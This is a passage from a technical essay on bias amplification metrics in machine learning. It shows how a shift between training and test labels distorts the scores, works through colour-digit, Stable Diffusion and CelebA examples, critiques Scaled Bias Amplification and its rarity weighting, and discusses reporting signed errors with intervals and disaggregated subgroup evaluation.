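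Nair and colleagues repeated the masking test with a captioning model. DPA rose steadily for gender, as expected. For race, it rose from −0.002 to 0.10, then fell to −0.19 and −0.47 as the masking increased, even though the model was relying more on the background. DPA also gives one total for each direction, so if a model exaggerates the link between women and cooking but weakens the link between men and gardening, the two changes can still cancel.

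## How a shift between training and test data distorts amplification scores

Most amplification scores compare a model's predictions on the test images with the labels of the training images. If an attribute and a label occur together more often in one set than in the other, the score changes even when the model makes no mistakes.

### Two terms in one score

Take all the images that share an attribute, such as a kitchen background, and let P be the share of them that show a woman. Adding and subtracting the true share in the test set splits the usual score in two:

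$$\underbrace{\hat P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{train}}}_{\text{usual score}} = \underbrace{\hat P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{test}}}_{\text{model's error}} + \underbrace{P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{train}}}_{\text{shift}}$$

The hat marks predictions. Only the first term depends on the model. The second term compares two sets of labels, so anyone could calculate it before training.

Suppose women appear in 70% of the kitchen images in the training set and 85% of those in the test set. A classifier that identifies everyone correctly gets a score of +15 points, entirely because of the shift. If women appeared in only 60% of the test images and a classifier predicted women in 70%, its score would be zero, even though it had labelled too many people as women.

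A model with perfect accuracy has zero bias amplification only if there is no shift between the training and test data. Wang and Russakovsky state the result without this condition, and they mention the assumption only to explain why the original score needs no test labels. The same identity holds for their directional score, with rates in place of shares.

Splitting one collection of images at random into training and test sets keeps the shift between the two sets small. Researchers who measure unbiased accuracy instead make the shift as large as they can.

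### Colours and digits

Suppose each of ten digits has its own colour in 99% of the training images, and the test set assigns colours at random. Of the red training images, 99% show the digit that is usually red. In the test set, only 10% of the red images show that digit. *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021) gives the same 10% figure for the unbiased test set of a similar benchmark.

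A perfect classifier labels 10% of the red test images as the usual digit, so its score is 0.10 − 0.99 = −0.89, or 0.89 in absolute value. A classifier that uses only colour gives every red image that label, so its score is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01. By this measure, the classifier that ignores shape has almost no bias amplification.

A classifier that decides by colour in some images and correctly by shape in the rest falls between the two:

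| Images classified by colour | Unbiased accuracy | Model's error | Shift | Usual score, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | −0.89 | 0.89 |
| Half | 55% | +0.45 | −0.89 | 0.44 |
| All | 10% | +0.90 | −0.89 | 0.01 |

In this family of classifiers, the absolute score is the distance between accuracy and 0.11, so choosing the lowest-scoring model would mean choosing almost the least accurate one.

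Dwivedi and colleagues published multi-attribute scores for FB-CMNIST, the digits with two colour biases. These are the versions that weight all combinations equally:

| Bias ratio q | ERM | BAdd | GMBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 14.34 | 16.78 | 16.69 |
| 0.95 | 14.41 | 12.41 | 12.38 |
| 0.99 | 14.54 | 22.82 | 26.66 |

At a bias ratio of q = 0.99, the scores rise with accuracy, as the calculation predicts. ERM classified 25.5% of the test images correctly, BAdd 69.5% and GMBM 74.6%. The variance of the changes follows the same order, from 388 for ERM to above 850 for GMBM. Dwivedi and colleagues cite GMBM's variance as a sign that the score is unstable, but GMBM is also the most accurate of the three.

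The other rows fit less well. At q = 0.95 the shift for a single colour is still 0.85, so the more accurate methods should again score higher, but they score lower. ERM's score is nearly constant, although its accuracy fell sharply as the bias grew. The published numbers are also too small for the formula. If the test colours are random and the average covers single colours and pairs, a perfect classifier should score about 82 at q = 0.99 on the paper's scale. The calculation or the test data must therefore differ from the description. The identity doesn't depend on these results, but they are only partial evidence of how much the shift matters in practice.

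### Prompts that differ from captions

A larger demonstration comes from programs that generate images. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared images made by Stable Diffusion, which draws a picture from a written prompt, with its training data, the captioned web images of LAION. They chose 62 occupations and generated 500 images for each occupation with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". For the training side, they sampled 500 images whose captions mentioned the occupation. Software then classified each face as a man's or a woman's. Their score for an occupation is

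$$|G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

where G and T are the percentages of women in the generated and training images. A positive score means that the generated images are further from an even split.

The first result was an average amplification of 12.57 percentage points. Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers, for example, and 10% of the generated ones. But more than half of the training captions stated the person's gender, while the prompts never did. Captions also mentioned gender more often when it was unusual for the job. For images of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women mentioned it, compared with 30% of those for men. Women made up 10% of the training images of engineers whose captions had no gender words, the same share as in the generated images.

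Seshadri and colleagues then repeated the comparison with training images whose captions were more like the prompts:

| Training captions used | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Both conditions | 4.35 |

The similarity between training captions and prompts matters because a caption also indicates what kind of picture to expect. A training caption that mentions a president may be about the head of a business association, but Stable Diffusion mostly generated heads of state when given the prompt "A photo of the face of a president".

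When the researchers used the training captions as prompts, average amplification fell to 0.68 points. This average understates what the model adds by itself, because some captions, such as "female mechanic", specify a gender, and the model generated the specified gender 98.4% of the time. The better estimate is 2.05 points, the amplification for captions without gender words. Both figures were statistically distinguishable from zero.

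The size of the remaining effect is uncertain for two reasons. The wording of the prompt still matters a lot: with both conditions applied, amplification was 1.11 points for the prompt about a face but 8.72 for "A portrait photo of" someone. Seshadri and colleagues also left out occupations that leaned towards one gender in the training images and the other in the generated ones. Their formula would not have given sensible results for these occupations, but they may include some of the largest changes.

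Correcting the amplification score does not change what users see. Someone who asks for an engineer without further detail still gets a woman one time in ten. The correction matters for choosing a remedy, because it suggests rewriting captions to resemble real prompts instead of looking for a fault in the training procedure.

### When the baseline is known

Later work avoided the mismatch by controlling the training data. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) trained generators on coloured digits and on faces in which age was correlated with gender, then requested images with the same class labels as in training. These generators start from random noise and remove it in steps, and a setting called the guidance scale controls how strongly the requested class steers each step. The same trained network produced images that showed the association less often than the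 training images when guidance was weak and steps were few, and more often when guidance was strong.

Stable Diffusion was also sensitive to these settings. When Roos and colleagues increased the number of steps, the share of men among its pictures of lawyers rose from 94.9% to 98.7%. They did not know the share of men among LAION's pictures of lawyers, so they made no claim about amplification in that case. An amplification score for a generator should come with the generator's settings, because it depends on them just as a classifier's score depends on its threshold.

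In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used generators that produce faces without prompts or guidance. They compared how often each CelebA attribute appeared in 10,000 generated faces and in the validation images. The average difference was at least 3.25 points for attributes that vary by degree and 0.71 points for attributes that are either present or absent.

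Labelling partly explains the gap between these two figures. A classifier had to label the generated faces, and when an attribute varies by degree, many faces lie close to the classifier's threshold, so a slight overall change moves many of them across it. Zhang and colleagues used the same classifier for both sets of faces, which removes some of its error but not this sensitivity. For generated images, the identity in effect has a third term, which is labelling error.

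The most extensive comparison so far is *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which adds automatic gender labels to all the people detected in a collection of 400 million images. Across thousands of social categories such as "sailor", a linear fit on the share of women in the training images explained 60–70% of the variation in gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. This is good evidence that the models' associations largely come from their data, but it does not measure amplification. A model that doubled every category's distance from an even split would amplify bias, yet the training data would still explain 100% of the variation.

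### Scaled Bias Amplification

Dwivedi and colleagues recognised that their multi-attribute score mixes a shift in the data with the model's own errors, and they proposed Scaled Bias Amplification (SBA) to separate them. It replaces the training labels with the test labels:

$$\text{SBA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal G||\mathcal M|}\sum_{g,\,m}\frac{\left|\hat P_{\text{test}}(g\mid m) - P_{\text{test}}(g\mid m)\right|}{\sqrt{n_m+\epsilon}}$$

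P(g | m) is the share of images with attribute combination m that have label g, such as the share of faces with lipstick that are women's. $n_m$ is the number of test images with that combination, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Iofinova and colleagues had already used test labels as the baseline for their pruned networks.

SBA corrects the order of the two colour-digit classifiers. The perfect classifier scores zero. For the classifier that uses only colour, the predicted share is 0.9 too high for each colour's usual digit and 0.1 too low for each of the other nine, so the average absolute difference is 0.18. With 1,000 test images of each colour, dividing by √1,000 gives a score of 0.006.

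The published scores are:

| Method | FB-CMNIST, q = 0.90 | q = 0.95 | q = 0.99 | CelebA | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.26 | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| BAdd | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 1.39 | 0.15 |
| GMBM | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

On the digits, the scores now agree with accuracy at every bias ratio, unlike the multi-attribute scores. Dwivedi and colleagues describe the scores of BAdd and GMBM as low and stable, though both scores rose about sixfold between q = 0.90 and q = 0.99.

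Some of these values are impossible under the formula. For any combination, the gaps between predicted and true shares add up to at most 2, so their average over ten digits is at most 0.2, and the weights can only reduce it. ERM's scores on the digits are all above 0.2. With two genders the limit is 1, but BAdd scored 1.39 on CelebA. The paper must have rescaled the scores without mentioning it. A factor of 100 is plausible, since Zhao and colleagues multiply all their scores by 100. On that scale, a classifier that used only colour would score about 0.6 on single colours and 1.8 on pairs of colours.

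### What the test baseline leaves out

SBA measures how far the predictions distort the shares in the test set, which is not amplification, despite its name. If women appear in 70% of the kitchen images in the training labels and 60% in the test labels, predicted shares of 70% and 50% get the same score, although only the first moves towards the training share. Telling them apart requires the sign of the error and the direction of the association in training.

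Opposite errors can also cancel. Take 10,000 test images of people with lipstick, of whom 100 are men. In CelebA about 0.6% of men and 80.6% of women wear it, according to Sarridis and colleagues, so this is not an extreme case. Two invented classifiers make different mistakes:

| | Men labelled as women | Women labelled as men | Accuracy on men | Accuracy on women | Predicted share of men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
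| Classifier A | 80 | 80 | 20% | 99.2% | 1.0% |
| Classifier B | 3 | 297 | 97% | 97% | 3.9% |

Classifier A misidentifies four out of five men, but its SBA is zero because it predicts exactly the right number of men. Classifier B is equally accurate for both sexes but gets a worse score. Equal error rates can change the predicted shares of men and women when one group is larger, since 3% of a large group is many more people than 3% of a small one.

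Something similar may have happened on CelebA. BAdd's SBA there is nearly four times ERM's, yet its bias-conflicting accuracy was several points higher for both lipstick and makeup. There is no way to check this without counts of each kind of error. Anyone who chose between the two by SBA would have picked ERM, which did worse on the images that mitigation should help.

The first term of the identity has the same weakness because it also counts predictions without checking whether each one is correct. Tokas and colleagues partly address this in their own score by first adding random errors to the true labels, as in the leakage comparison. They repeat this to obtain a confidence interval. For Classifier B, these errors would change the share of men in the labels by about as much as the classifier does, so little difference between the two would remain.

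### Weighting by rarity

Dwivedi and colleagues divide by √n both to keep noisy estimates for rare attributes from dominating the score and to give rarer attributes more weight. These aims conflict, and the formula achieves only the second.

Suppose a classifier mislabels 10% of images at random, in either direction equally often, so that it has no systematic tendency. Chance still leaves a gap between the predicted and true shares, and the gap is larger when there are fewer images:

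| Test images with the attribute | Average gap due to chance | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.013 | 0.05 | 0.0006 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.0025 |
| 25 | 0.048 | 0.20 | 0.0096 |
| 4 | 0.086 | 0.50 | 0.043 |

An attribute with four images contributes about 70 times as much noise as one with 400, compared with about seven times as much if the weights were equal. The weight falls as the number of images n increases, but it would have to rise to keep noise from dominating.

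The weight also makes the score depend on the size of the test set. Quadrupling the number of test images while keeping all proportions the same would halve the score. ERM's 0.37 on CelebA and 0.84 on COCO therefore can't be compared, nor can results from two papers that used different portions of the same dataset. Within one test set, the weights are the same for every model, so comparisons between models are consistent, though rare attributes still have too much influence. GMBM's advantage over ERM on CelebA (0.35 against 0.37) has no error bar and could easily be noise.

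### What to report

Since one number cannot separate the model's error from the shift, the sensible thing is to report both, with signs, for each pairing of attribute and group. Here is an invented example for a classifier of gender, in a dataset where half of all the training images show women. The shares are percentages of women, and the last four columns come from the test set:

| Object | Test images | Training share | Test share | Predicted share | Shift | Model's error | Accuracy on women | Accuracy on men |
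|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oven | 400 | 60 | 50 | 57 | −10 | +7 ± 3 | 94% | 80% |
| Skis | 400 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 ± 4 | 81% | 88% |
| Bicycle | 25 | 40 | 56 | 48 | +16 | −8 ± 15 | 79% | 91% |

The classifier strengthened the association between ovens and women by 7 points, but because of the shift between training and test data, the usual score is 57 − 60 = −3, which would normally be read as a slight weakening. The error for skis is zero, although the accuracies show that the classifier mislabelled 60 people. The error for bicycles is in the direction of the training association with men, but the test set is too small to support a conclusion.

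The ± values are approximate 95% intervals. If the classifier labels a men as women and b women as men among n images, the model's error is (a − b)/n, and its standard error is

$$\frac1n\sqrt{a+b-\frac{(a-b)^2}{n}}$$

For ovens, a is 40 and b is 12, which gives 1.8 points. The shift is also uncertain. With 25 test images of bicycles, the uncertainty in the true share is about 19 points either way, so even a 16-point shift could be due to chance.

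These intervals cover only the choice of test images. Variation between random seeds adds further uncertainty, which can be larger. Wang and Russakovsky point out that even a model trained without randomness can have error bars if one resamples the test set or varies the split between training and test images. Resampling works for a signed difference, but for averages of absolute values it adds the second layer of noise that Lum and colleagues describe.

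Zhao and colleagues object that separate values for every pair are hard to interpret and make models cumbersome to compare. This is a fair objection, because FB-CMNIST has 120 single colours and pairs of colours, and if each had one such interval, about six would exclude zero by chance alone. A summary is useful if the researchers choose it before seeing the results and report the full table with it. Leaving out small groups makes the table shorter, but Lum and colleagues warn that this can exclude people who are already marginalised. If the small groups stay in, readers can see just as plainly from the wide intervals that there is little evidence about them.

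Attention maps can help identify the part of an image behind an error, which output scores do not show. *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measures the overlap between the regions that most affect a classifier's answer and the outline of the bird in Waterbirds. As the researchers raised the training bias from 50% to 100%, the overlap score fell from 0.72 to 0.42 and worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21%. The maps show only location, so they cannot distinguish a bird's shape from its colour.

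In that experiment, worst-group accuracy was only 81% even when bird and background were uncorrelated in the training data. A classifier with 81% worst-group accuracy may therefore have no shortcut to remove.

### When equal accuracy is not the best possible

Even the best possible model can have unequal accuracies in such a table. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examine the measurement of performance separately for each subgroup, mainly in medical prediction. They show that the best possible predictor generally performs differently across subgroups when their data are distributed differently.

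Suppose no classifier can be right on more than 99% of sharp photographs and 70% of blurred ones, regardless of who is in them. If 90% of the photographs of one group are sharp, but only 50% of the photographs of another group are, the highest possible accuracy is 96.1% on the first group and 84.5% on the second. A model with equal accuracy on both groups would have to do worse than it could on the first, without doing any better on the second.

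Weighted evaluation can test this explanation. Reweighting both groups so that 70% of the photographs are sharp gives an accuracy of 90.3% for each, so sharpness accounts for the whole difference. A gap that remained after reweighting would point to another cause, such as a shortcut. Pfohl and colleagues recommend using such comparisons alongside the plain subgroup figures and an explicit causal account of why the subgroups differ.

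Choosing what to control for involves a value judgment. If one group's photographs are blurred because its clinics have older cameras, the model may be the best available for those images, yet the group's patients still get worse diagnoses. Controlling for sharpness would explain the gap but not make it acceptable, and the remedy would be better cameras.

Neither kind of comparison is reliable when the test images misrepresent the people the model will be used on. If a hospital scans one group only when the disease is already obvious, the test set contains easy cases for that group, and a model can look equally accurate for everyone while missing the group's early disease. Pfohl and colleagues show that tests on the selected data can fail to reveal this unless the analyst makes assumptions about how the selection happened. This is also a shift, but between the test set and actual use, and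 the two-term identity cannot measure it because the true labels for the patients who were not scanned are unknown.
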